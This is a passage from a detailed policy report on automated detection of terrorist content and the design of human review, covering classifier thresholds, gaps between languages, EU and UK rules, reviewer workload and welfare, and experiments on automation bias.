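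Faculty's figures are also less precise than they appear. The company tested the classifier on about 100,000 files that it had not used for training. Even if nearly all of them were innocent, an error rate of 0.005% means only about five mistakes. With so few mistakes, the true number of false flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 580 a day at five million daily uploads. Faculty also chose its threshold after seeing the results on these same files, which tends to make the reported performance slightly too good. The test covered one group's propaganda in 2018, so it doesn't show how well today's detectors find other material.

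### Moving the threshold

Suppose the operator lowers the threshold to catch more of the 100 extremist videos. Recall rises to 99%, but the share of innocent videos that the classifier passes falls from 99.995% to 99.9%. The 99% and 99.9% figures are invented, but the trade-off is typical.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags a day | 94 | 99 |
| False flags a day | about 250 | about 5,000 |
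| Extremist videos missed | 6 | 1 |
| Precision | 27% | 2% |
| Reviewer time at two minutes a video | 11.5 hours | 170 hours |
| Reviewer time at 15 seconds a video | 1.4 hours | 21 hours |

The looser threshold finds five more extremist videos and adds about 4,750 false flags, or 950 for each extra find. At two minutes a video, its queue needs more than 21 people working eight-hour shifts, whereas the strict queue needs one or two. Allowing only 15 seconds a video would cut the 21 people to three, but a reviewer can't judge a ten-minute sermon in that time, so the quality of the review would fall.

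Faculty wrote that a single analyst could screen the 250 false flags in a day. At two minutes each, they would take a little over eight hours, so the claim is about right for the false flags alone. However, the analyst does not know in advance which flags are false and must also watch the other 94 flagged videos.

Whether five more finds justify 4,750 more false flags depends on what a flag does. If it only sends a video to a reviewer, a false flag takes up staff time and causes some loss of privacy. If it removes the video, the looser threshold removes about 5,000 lawful videos every day. An operator that uses one score for several actions therefore needs several thresholds, with the strictest for the action that is hardest to undo. Larkspur has ruled out removing new posts on a score alone, so it can use a lower threshold than a platform that deletes automatically.

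Vendors often present this choice as a curve that plots recall against the share of innocent items left unflagged, with one point for each possible threshold. The curve is useful for comparing two products, but it leaves out the base rate, so a product with 2% precision can have a curve that looks nearly perfect. A buyer should instead ask how many flags a day to expect on its own service and how many of them will be wrong.

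### Ranking posts for reviewers

Tonneau and colleagues tested detectors on a sample that resembles a platform's real traffic, which few studies have done. They drew 540,000 original tweets from all 375 million tweets and retweets posted publicly in 24 hours in September 2022. The sample covers eight languages and four countries where English dominates. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet under Twitter's hate speech policy at the time. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

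No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. The researchers tested the most popular free classifiers, Google's moderation service Perspective, and GPT-5.1. Many of the highest-scoring non-hateful tweets they inspected were offensive but did not insult a protected group. Others quoted hateful language or mentioned it without endorsing it. Part of the difficulty is that the human labellers agreed only moderately on the labels.

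The scores were still useful for ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets with 2,900 hateful ones, that top slice would contain 32,000 tweets, about 1,450 of them hateful. A reviewer who read only this slice would find one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in every 345 when reading at random. Automatically deleting the whole slice would remove more than 30,000 tweets that were not hateful.

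Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a review team. Their program ranked tweets by a combination of the hate score and the attention each tweet had received in its first ten minutes. Three reviewers judged every tweet independently, at 100 tweets an hour each. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, the team would have prevented an average of 24.5% of users' exposure to hate speech across six languages. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, and doing so in all eight languages would have cost 7.9%.

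Reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets would have cost about twice as much, 16.6% of revenue. The gap arises because two-thirds of the hateful tweets attracted no attention in their first ten minutes. The simulation assumes that reviewers remove every hateful tweet they see, and remove it in time, so it measures how well the ranking directs their work and leaves out their mistakes.

Hate speech is related to terrorist content, but detecting one is different from detecting the other. Instructions for making a weapon, for example, need not insult anyone, and some official propaganda carries a logo and may be easier to recognise than an insult. The general lesson probably applies to terrorist content, which is also rare and dependent on context, but the percentages do not.

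Larkspur should rank suspected propaganda by score and audience size, because propaganda does its harm by reaching people. It should put possible threats to life in a separate queue that isn't ordered by audience size, because a message that announces an attack may have only one reader.

A ranked queue also has a threshold, the point where reviewers run out of time. Nobody chooses this threshold, and it moves every day with the number of posts and staff on shift. The Hyderabad newspaper's post waited below such a point in Meta's queue for correcting mistakes. An operator can avoid this by setting a maximum waiting time and having reviewers check a small random sample from the bottom of the queue.

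### Gaps between languages and dialects

A single accuracy figure for a whole service can hide very large differences between languages. Tonneau and colleagues measured how well the best existing detector in each language ranked hateful tweets above others, using average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. A random ordering scores about the same as the base rate. Perspective was the best detector in all eight languages, so the table compares the same product across languages.

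| Language | Hateful tweets in a random 30,000 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.21 |
| German | 74 | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.02 |

Some of the variation comes from the base rate, since detection is easier where hateful tweets are more common. The base rate cannot explain the Turkish result, because hateful tweets were more than twice as common in Turkish as in English and the detector was still far worse at ranking them. The Portuguese and Indonesian figures are each based on fewer than 40 hateful tweets and could easily change with another sample.

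Weak ranking also increases the number of moderators needed. In the simulation, about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most exposure in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. The number of moderators Twitter reported for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have prevented almost no exposure in those languages.

Macdonald and colleagues report, citing internal Facebook documents leaked in 2021, that 77% of the Arabic material Facebook had removed for promoting terrorism should have stayed up. That is a precision of 23% for posts already taken down, whereas Faculty's 27% applies to flags that a person had yet to check.

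Detection can be less accurate for some dialects of a language than for others. During the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, Facebook deleted reports about Israeli forces storming the Al-Aqsa Mosque because the hashtag #AlAqsa was on a block list. A later review of the company's conduct raised the possibility that its Arabic classifiers made more errors on Palestinian Arabic and that some posts went to reviewers who did not know the dialect. Macdonald and colleagues cite similar problems with the English written in India and Kenya.

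These problems arise even when an operator limits the languages it searches in. GIFCT wrote its keyword lists mainly in English and Arabic, but the trial returned posts in more than 54 languages, many of which its staff could not read. Machine translation helps to sort such posts, but it can lose the slang, irony or religious phrasing that a judgement depends on.

### Tests to pass before launch

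Larkspur should write down its pass marks before anyone sees the results, because a team that has spent a year on a detector is likely to find reasons to accept any score. The tests should use the exact version and threshold that Larkspur will deploy.

1. **False flags on ordinary posts.** Staff draw a random sample from the service, and native speakers label it. The sample has to be large. If the system raises no false flags among 60,000 innocent posts, Larkspur can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.005%. A clean result on 1,000 posts shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%.

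2. **Recall on verified terrorist content.** A random sample will contain almost none. At one case in 50,000, Larkspur would have to label seven million posts to find 140, which is roughly the number it needs to measure a recall of about 90% to within five percentage points. It therefore has to assemble a separate set from past removals and outside experts. The result will probably be too high, since people have already found everything in the set, and only audits after launch can show what the system misses.

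3. **Each language and dialect separately.** If Larkspur cannot gather enough Urdu posts to measure an error rate, it should keep the detector off Urdu posts and rely on users' reports until it can.

4. **Pairs that differ only in context.** Researchers already test hate speech detectors with short, purpose-built examples, in a collection called HateCheck. Larkspur can write its own pairs, such as a claim of responsibility and a news report that quotes it, or a slogan and a post that mocks it. It should add plain sentences that mention Muslims, mosques or Gaza. The Hyderabad newspaper's report on Afghan schools would be a good item. The pass mark should limit how many of the lawful versions the system flags.

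5. **Recent material.** The developers train the model on posts from before a certain date and test it on posts from after that date. A sharp fall in accuracy means that the model depends on old names and events and will need frequent retraining.

6. **Matching in both directions.** Staff check that the system recognises copies that ordinary apps have compressed or resized. They also run a large set of harmless pictures through it, including news photographs and company logos, to see how many it would block.

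7. **The workload.** Larkspur multiplies the expected number of flags by the time a proper review takes and compares the result with the hours its reviewers actually have in each language. The plan needs spare hours for the days after an attack, when both propaganda and news coverage surge. If the hours do not fit, Larkspur should hire more reviewers or raise the threshold, and leave the time for each review alone.

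8. **A silent run.** For a few weeks the system scores live posts without acting on them, and reviewers judge a sample of what it would have flagged. This is the first real measurement of precision at Larkspur's own base rate.

Larkspur has to repeat the tests whenever the model, the threshold or the list of fingerprints changes substantially. Some developers set a classifier to retrain itself on new posts, and Macdonald and colleagues warn that the retrained model may then reach users before a person has checked it. Larkspur can prevent this by keeping the old version in use until the new one has passed the tests.

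## Designing the human review stage

Under Larkspur's purpose statement, a flag on a new post can only send the post to a reviewer. The quality of the review depends on choices the managers make beforehand, only a few of which the law settles: which flags must wait for a reviewer, who reviews them, what the reviewer sees on the screen, how long the reviewer has for each case and who can change the outcome.

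### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the most detailed legal standard for human oversight. As of December 2026, neither it nor the Act's other duties for high-risk uses apply yet, and Article 14 will never cover Larkspur's scoring of posts. Larkspur's managers can still use the article as a specification.

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

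- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure

An operator could meet all five conditions and still have reviewers who approve every flag. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no minimum accuracy for reviewers. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

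A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's camera matches a visitor with a watchlist, two people must each confirm the match before a guard stops the visitor. According to a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the two may work for different organisations, one may be the system's operator, and it can be enough for the system to log their separate checks automatically. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as passport gates.

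The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match is most likely to end in detention in these settings. A police force that finds the second check too slow still has to cite a law that exempts it.

Article 5 of the Terrorist Content Online Regulation, the 2021 law that defines terrorist content, already applies. A platform has duties under it once a national authority decides that the platform is "exposed to terrorist content", for example because it has received two or more removal orders in 12 months. The platform must then take specific measures against such content, but it can choose which ones. If it chooses automated tools, it must provide safeguards, in particular human oversight and verification, to ensure accuracy and avoid removing material that is not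 terrorist content. Article 5 does not specify whether a person must decide before content is removed or may check the removal afterwards.

Authorities have rarely used Article 5, and FRA found that most authorities and platforms had no practical experience with it. Some of the officials responsible said they would examine how a platform's measures affect fundamental rights. Others said national law did not give them this task, or doubted they had the training for it. A platform therefore cannot rely on the authority to tell it whether its human review is good enough.

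In Britain, the regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 largely through codes of practice. According to an official memorandum, *Shared EM to for Crisis Response Measures*, a provider that follows all the relevant measures in a code counts as having complied, but it may choose other measures if it can show that they work equally well.

These codes are about to change. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) announced that on 16 November 2026 the minister for online safety laid before Parliament amendments to four codes and a new code on "proactive technologies", tools that look for illegal content without waiting for a user's report. CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* reported that Ofcom expects the new duties to take effect in early 2027 if Parliament approves them, so they are not in force in December 2026.

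LBC's *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material* reports that the package asks relevant services to use hash matching to find and remove known terrorism content. The measure Murray describes for previously unidentified material concerns images of child sexual abuse. Ofcom wants to go further and direct certain services to use particular tools, and Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reports that Ofcom will consult on this in 2027.

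Ofcom's codes describe human review most clearly for a different harm, intimate images shared without consent. Under the *Draft amendments to illegal content codes of practice*, a provider with enough confidence in its matching technology may in some circumstances treat a match as illegal and take it down at once. Otherwise it should treat the match as a reason for suspicion and review the content. Human moderators should also check "an appropriate proportion" of what the tool detects, depending partly on how reliable the tool is. Larkspur should think carefully before copying this arrangement for terrorist material, because newsrooms often have a good reason to show footage of an attack, whereas posting a stranger's intimate pictures is hardly ever justified.

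Ofcom also has a stronger power over individual services. It may issue a "Technology Notice" requiring a service to deal with terrorist content when Ofcom considers this necessary and proportionate (Ofcom, 2026). In May 2026 it published guidance on these notices and advised the government on minimum accuracy standards for detection tools, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Accuracy standards for the tools do not determine how well human reviewers must perform.

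### Which flags wait for a person

Much of the evidence on how platforms run human review comes from the FRA study. Between July 2024 and January 2025, FRA staff interviewed three groups: officials who apply the regulation, employees of online services, and experts from universities and civil society, some of whom had worked in content moderation. The interviews lasted 90 minutes on average. Everyone spoke anonymously, so readers cannot tell which company a description fits. FRA did not time moderators at work, so its figures on speed and quotas rely on what interviewees reported.

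Platform employees told FRA that a person generally assesses suspected terrorist content before it is removed. But others with moderation experience said that platforms remove hash matches automatically, and that some also let a classifier remove posts that seem clear-cut, such as an image of a headless body. One interviewee said that during high-risk events, such as public protests, everything the tools flagged as potentially problematic was removed first and reviewed by a person up to 24 hours later. These removals can be reversed, but a post calling people to a protest that evening is useless if it is restored the next morning.

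Larkspur's system removes a post before human review only if it is a copy of attack footage on the block list. Every other flagged post stays visible until someone has looked at it, so some real propaganda stays up while it waits for review. Larkspur can shorten that wait by hiring more reviewers, but a system that removes all flagged posts before review will remove some lawful ones however many reviewers it has.

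AI companies face the same choice with flagged conversations. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and hash matching among its detection tools, and adds that the company's team "may review" flagged content. Users cannot tell from that wording whether a person will review the content before the company closes an account. OpenAI could make this clear by publishing a short list of the actions that always require human review.

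### Who reviews

According to FRA, large platforms send content flagged by authorities to specialist in-house teams, while frontline moderators, who increasingly work for outside contractors, assess what automated tools flag. The reason is presumably cost, since automated tools produce the overwhelming majority of flags. The arrangement is odd because experts review posts that an official has already examined, while posts that only software has screened go to the people with the least training. Their training usually covers the obvious signs of terrorist content but not cultural and religious context.

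Employees of large platforms gave FRA a more favourable account. They said their companies have robust human moderation and that experts with different specialisms deal with terrorist content. Both accounts can be true, because a company may have excellent specialists who review only a small share of the content its software flags. At a smaller company, one person may cover terrorism along with several other subjects.

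Specialists cost more than frontline staff and are always in short supply, especially in less common languages. Frontline staff can handle far more posts and can judge an obvious recruitment video well enough. Larkspur should therefore assign flags first by language and dialect, then by difficulty. Language comes first because a fluent generalist can read an ambiguous post and ask an expert about the group it mentions, while a terrorism expert who depends on machine translation may not notice the ambiguity.

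Training should include lawful posts as well as unlawful ones. Van Ginkel and colleagues recommend examples from across the ideological spectrum, including satire and political criticism, and flowcharts that take every reviewer through the same questions. They also recommend training reviewers to recognise their own biases, since their politics or background can skew their judgement. Flowcharts make decisions more consistent, but this helps only if the rule behind them is sound, since reviewers can agree and still be wrong, as the two who removed the Hyderabad newspaper's post were.

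### What the reviewer sees

FRA's interviewees said that some platforms have detailed guidance only in English, even where moderators work in other languages. A reviewer has to apply an English definition of "glorify" to an Urdu or Arabic sentence, with no examples of how people use the words. Translating the guidance costs less than most other improvements. Larkspur should also have native speakers write new examples, because the slogans people use are often not translations of English ones.

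The reviewer also needs some context, such as the caption, any post being replied to and the account's recent public posts, which can show whether someone is mocking a slogan or repeating it. Each extra item takes time to review and intrudes a little more on the author's privacy, and a reviewer who reads years of someone's posts may find unrelated reasons for suspicion. Larkspur can show the caption, the thread and a few recent public posts by default, and log a reason whenever a reviewer asks for more.

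Highlighting suspicious words is a common aid for reviewers. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) cites studies in which highlights, or explanations of why a post breaks the rules, helped moderators work faster. Faster work is not necessarily more accurate, though. The Arabic word *shaheed*, or "martyr", is an obvious candidate for highlighting, and the Oversight Board found that Meta's approach to moderating it was too broad. Highlighting it would draw the reviewer's attention away from the rest of the sentence, which may be a death notice.

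The machine's score raises the same problem more sharply. Seeing "94% likely terrorist content" before reading a post can help a reviewer give more attention to uncertain cases and less to plain ones, but the reviewer may also stop looking for reasons to disagree. Article 14 calls for overseers to stay aware of this bias. Besides warning reviewers, Larkspur can hide the score until they have recorded a judgement and a short reason. If the score and the judgement differ, the reviewer can reconsider, and the log keeps both answers. This adds a few seconds to each case and gives Larkspur a record of what reviewers thought before they saw the score.

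Even when the score is hidden, reviewers know that every post in their queue was flagged. Larkspur can weaken that signal by mixing in some ordinary posts, but reviewers then have to spend time on those posts.

### How long a review takes

Interviewees told FRA that moderators have about 10 to 20 seconds to decide whether a flagged item is terrorist content. At that speed, one person judges 180 to 360 items an hour. The interviewees thought this might be enough time for simple cases but not for a post that depends on local context or an unfamiliar dialect. Even though tweets are short, reviewers in the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues had 36 seconds for each one.

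Managers need targets to plan shifts and to keep dangerous posts from waiting too long, but a target for the number of decisions rewards reviewers for choosing whichever option is quickest to justify. Larkspur could instead plan shifts using average times for each type of material, such as one minute for a short text and the full running time for a disputed video, and judge reviewers on accuracy rather than on their hourly count.

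The time a post waits for review needs its own limit. In May 2026 the social media company X promised to take no more than 24 hours on average, measured over three months, to assess suspected terrorist and hate content that UK users report through a dedicated tool (Ofcom, 2026). An average can be low even when some waits are very long, so X also committed to a maximum time for at least 85% of reports. Larkspur could apply the same two limits to posts that its machine flags.

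Both kinds of limit tend to fail after an attack. One interviewee told FRA that the online response to events such as the conflict after 7 October 2023 can easily overwhelm moderation, and that moderators who cannot keep up may remove content almost automatically. Ofcom's *Statement* (June 2026) recommends that services prepare a crisis protocol for such surges. Digital Watch's *Ofcom confirms platform crisis protocols under UK Online Safety Act* reports that Ofcom expects temporary response teams, a record of key decisions and a review afterwards. A temporary team is useful only if its members already know the rules, so Larkspur would have to train staff from other departments in advance. If the queue still grows, posts with small audiences and no sign of a threat should wait longer, and reviewers should still spend the normal amount of time on each post.

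### When a second person decides

Van Ginkel and colleagues recommend "four-eyes" review, in which two people assess a borderline case. Its effect depends on the catch rate, which is the share of the machine's false positives that reviewers reject, and the wrongful clearance rate, which is the share of correct flags that they dismiss.

Of the 344 flagged videos from Faculty's classifier, 94 are extremist and 250 are innocent. Suppose each reviewer has a catch rate of 80% and a wrongful clearance rate of 10%. These rates are invented, and the calculation also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently.

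| | One reviewer decides | Two must agree to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent videos removed | 50 | 10 |
| Extremist videos left up | about 9 | about 18 |
| Videos the second reviewer watches | none | about 135 |

Adding a second reviewer cuts wrongful removals by four-fifths but roughly doubles the number of extremist videos that stay up. The second reviewer watches only the videos the first wants to remove, which limits the extra work. The two disagree in about 48 cases. If Larkspur sends those videos to a specialist instead of leaving them up automatically, it can remove some of the extremist ones.

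For threats to life, the rule should be reversed, so that two people must agree before anyone dismisses a flag. With the same invented rates, reviewers would wrongly dismiss about one in 100 real threats instead of ten, but would pass on 36 of every 100 false alarms instead of 20. That trade is reasonable if the next step is a closer look by a specialist, but not if it is a police visit.

The benefit of a second review shrinks quickly when the reviewers share a blind spot or the second can see the first's decision. Larkspur should hide the first verdict and, where it can, choose a second reviewer from a different team or background.

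### Handling doubt and disagreement

FRA's interviewees said that many outsourced moderators have a limit on how many difficult cases they can escalate, as well as a target for decisions. One described a moderator who can escalate only one case an hour and so clicks "Remove" on the next hard one, "because that's the safer thing". At 10 to 20 seconds an item, that is one escalation for every 180 to 360 decisions. Unless hard cases are extremely rare, the moderator has to guess at most of them.

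Companies have a similar reason to prefer removal, since they are far more likely to be penalised for missing an attack video than for removing a news report. An expert told FRA that platforms face legal risk only when they remove too little. That slightly overstates the case, because the EU's Digital Services Act also obliges them to have due regard to users' fundamental rights when they moderate. Some officials expected companies to prefer keeping posts up, reasoning that a platform's business depends on its users' posts.

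To keep moderators from passing every awkward post to scarce specialists, Larkspur can let anyone escalate and check each week who escalates most and why. This is less damaging than a limit on escalation, which would also protect the specialists. If one reviewer escalates forty posts about the same slogan, the guidance on that slogan is probably unclear. The specialist's answer should go back to the reviewer with a reason, so that the next such post needs no escalation.

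A reviewer must also be able to overrule the system without asking a manager. In practice, this depends on small details of the software. If "Remove" takes one click and "Keep" takes a written justification, tired reviewers will choose "Remove", so both buttons should require a short reason. Once a reviewer has cleared a post, the system should not flag it again under the same rule, or the post will eventually reach someone who removes it.

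This authority lets a careful reviewer save a news report, but a careless or partisan one can use it to clear propaganda. Specialists should therefore check a sample of decisions to clear material and decisions not to, and be able to change them. A senior manager may overrule a specialist, but only in writing. Staff who deal with advertisers or governments should have no say in individual cases.

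### Protecting reviewers from the material

People who review extremist content watch killings and read threats as part of their job. Macdonald and colleagues report that moderators at outside contractors have consistently described serious mental health problems and a lack of meaningful support. Some work in the same building as the platform's own employees but don't receive the same benefits. Research reviewed by Park and colleagues has found burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress among moderators. Distress also drives experienced moderators to leave, and the platform loses their knowledge of its hardest cases.

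One remedy is to soften what reviewers see. Earlier experiments found that blurring images or showing them in greyscale improved moderators' emotional responses without making their decisions worse. In a study of video, people found a cartoon effect useful for reducing negative emotions. Macdonald and colleagues suggest another approach, in which a moderator asks an AI system questions about an image and may never have to look at it. This is risky when the moderator is supposed to check a machine's judgement, because the decision would depend on a machine's description.

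Text is harder to soften because the harm lies in its meaning. Park and colleagues built HateBuffer, a tool that covers the name of the group under attack and rewrites insults in milder words. They divided 80 people into four groups and had them moderate comments on a fictional news site in a simulated task. One group saw the original comments, another saw them with the target covered, and a third saw the milder wording. The fourth saw both changes and could click to reveal the original.

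Accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.80 in all the groups. The people who saw milder wording, with or without the option to reveal the original, found slightly more of the hateful comments. The groups did not differ in tiredness or negative emotion afterwards, but in interviews participants described the tool as a buffer that gave them time to prepare for the hateful text. A short simulation is a weak test of harm that builds up over months, so it is still unclear whether such a tool would help someone who does this work every day.

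Participants who saw altered comments also rated the hatred as less severe. This may be harmless for insults, but it would be dangerous in a queue of possible threats, where the exact target and wording are the evidence. Larkspur could blur images by default and let the reviewer reveal them, offer the same for abusive text, and leave threats unaltered.

Breaks help too, though the evidence on how to fill them is mixed. In one experiment, pictures of landscapes and baby animals reduced negative emotions among people labelling videos of car accidents. In another, similar pictures showed no benefit for people moderating racist, sexist and threatening text. Larkspur can do more by limiting the hours anyone spends on violent material, rotating people to other work and paying for clinical support. Contractors' staff should get the same protections, and Larkspur can require this in the contract.

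### Replacing reviewers with AI

Platforms have been cutting their human review teams. FRA's interviewees said companies were laying off moderators, outsourcing their work and automating more of it for economic reasons. Van Ginkel and colleagues found large companies investing heavily in automated detection while using fewer human moderators. Both warn that this weakens review of the posts that need it most, those whose meaning depends on irony, coded language or local knowledge.

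The case for the change is serious. A model doesn't suffer from watching executions, can work through a surge and costs much less. Human reviewers who have 15 seconds to decide and can no longer escalate a case may not be much better than a model. One of FRA's interviewees thought that the machine produced only slightly more false positives than overworked moderators. Some interviewees questioned the push for human moderation until companies provide enough staff, better conditions and guidance.

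That is a good argument against bad human review, but it doesn't show that a model can do the same job. GPT-5.1 produced many false flags in the test by Tonneau and colleagues, so a newer model would have to perform well in a test on Larkspur's own posts. Some platforms still relied heavily on people in 2024. According to X's transparency report for that year, which Park and colleagues cite, automated systems alone accounted for only 0.25% of the platform's more than two million removals of hateful posts.

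Using a second model to check the first is a different safeguard from using a person, because two models trained on similar examples may make the same mistake about the same dialect. Larkspur could use a model to clear obvious false flags, such as a car review that mentions "bombing" along a road, and have people check a sample of what it clears. This would give reviewers more time for the remaining flags, unless the company cut their hours by the same amount.

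### Routing four flags

The table applies these choices to four flags at Larkspur. The times are starting points, which the company should adjust after its silent run.

| Flag | Before a person looks | First review | Second person and escalation | If no suitable reviewer is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known video:** a full-length copy of an attacker's livestream matches the block list | The system blocks the upload and tells the user | None for each copy; a reviewer checks a sample of blocks every day | A specialist can withdraw a fingerprint that blocks lawful material | The block stands, and the user can appeal |
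| **News clip:** a broadcaster's report includes eight seconds of the same footage | The post stays up | Someone who speaks the language watches the whole clip, with its caption and account, within four hours | Removal needs a second reviewer; a specialist settles any disagreement | The post stays up, and the wait appears in the daily report |
| **Ambiguous slogan:** a phrase in an Arabic dialect may praise an armed group or mourn a relative | The post stays up | A speaker of the dialect reads the thread and gives a verdict before seeing the score, within 24 hours | A second speaker judges without seeing the first verdict; doubtful cases go to a regional specialist | The post stays up while Larkspur asks an outside speaker |
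| **Specific threat:** a post names a synagogue and a time on Saturday | The post goes to the urgent queue and an alert goes to the specialist on duty | The specialist reads the unaltered post within 15 minutes and may hide it alone | Two people must agree to dismiss it; separate criteria govern any call to the police | The alert goes to the duty manager, who must respond at any hour |

The slogan row will probably be the hardest to staff, since it needs two speakers of the same dialect and a specialist to review a post that few people may ever see. If Larkspur cannot find these reviewers, it should switch the classifier off for that dialect, because nobody there could tell a correct flag from a false one.

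## Experiments on whether reviewers catch machine errors

Larkspur's routing rules assume that a reviewer who looks at a false flag will usually reject it. Experiments on people who receive advice from machines give some reason to doubt this, although the results vary widely with the task and the person. The best experiments had people identify aircraft, compare faces or label text, and none used terrorist content.

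Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission by removing a lawful post because the system flagged it, and an error of omission by missing a threat because the system didn't flag it. Reviewing flagged posts can prevent only errors of commission, since nobody looks at the unflagged ones.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means dismissing correct machine advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In a moderation queue, the cause is more likely to be false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that these often lead people to stop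 relying on an aid. A reviewer who has just dismissed fifty mistaken alerts may therefore dismiss a real threat.

### How two review teams change the same flags

In the worked example, Faculty's classifier produces 94 correct flags and 250 false ones a day. Suppose a sceptical team catches 90% of the false flags and wrongly clears 5% of the correct ones. It then removes 25 innocent videos and about 89 extremist ones. A more trusting team catches only 50% of the false flags but wrongly clears 2% of the correct ones.

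| | Extremist videos removed | Innocent videos removed | Share of removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review, and every flag leads to removal | 94 | 250 | 27% |
| Sceptical team | about 89 | 25 | 78% |
| Trusting team | about 92 | 125 | 42% |

Each day, the trusting team removes about three more extremist videos than the sceptical team and 100 more innocent ones. It is also worse at telling the two apart. A reviewer who rejected flags at random would reject correct and false ones equally often, so the difference between a team's rejection rates for false and correct flags is a rough measure of its skill. That difference is 85 percentage points for the sceptical team and 48 for the trusting team.

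Overall accuracy can hide this difference. On a site with far more extremist videos, the same classifier might produce 9,400 correct flags and 250 false ones. The sceptical team would then decide 94.9% of cases correctly and the trusting team 96.8%. Someone who approved every flag without watching the videos would score 97.4%, so a manager who ranked reviewers by overall accuracy would place that person above both teams.

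### Why rare errors are hard to notice

People who check a machine that is nearly always right seldom find errors, and they have other tasks that need their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, in which the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

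A better detector can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose Larkspur improves its classifier until it raises only 50 false flags a day instead of 250, but the reviewers, who now rarely see a mistake, catch 50% of the false flags instead of 90%. The improvement would save many hours of reviewing, but the reviewers would still remove 25 innocent videos a day, the same number as before.

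At launch, nearly three in four of the flags sent to Larkspur's reviewers would be false, so reviewers would be more likely to get used to dismissing them, which is dangerous in the queue for threats. Reviewers who check matches with known attack footage, where errors should be rare, are more likely to get used to approving them.

A heavy workload leaves reviewers less attention for each case. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on medical specialists, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Because the 560 include cases in which the advice was right, the specialists must have followed more than 7% of the wrong advice. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement,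 but it made the resulting errors larger. The researchers had to discard some data and could not test this pattern statistically.

### AI advice in a military identification task

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest security experiment, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then completed ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

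People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. After adjusting for other differences, the estimated chance of switching their answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. This suggests a one-hour introduction to AI could make reviewers more trusting without improving their judgment. But the researchers did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so something else about these people may explain the pattern.

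Switching is also a poor measure of automation bias, because changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, little better than guessing between the two possible answers, so they had good reason to listen to almost any adviser.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while this description made little difference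 to the young members of the public.

The researchers suggest that military education helps. It may, but this comparison cannot isolate its effect. The cadets were all at one American academy, the public came from nine countries, and the surveys took place three years apart. The cadets were also much better at the task itself, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%. Adjusting for practice scores accounts for some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

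In the same experiment, Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and they conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, but only about 524 rounds would have included AI advice (236 cadets played five easier rounds each, with advice in four of the nine experimental conditions). The 516 therefore appear to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected the advice, so the true rate of aversion is probably much lower.

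### People checking face recognition results

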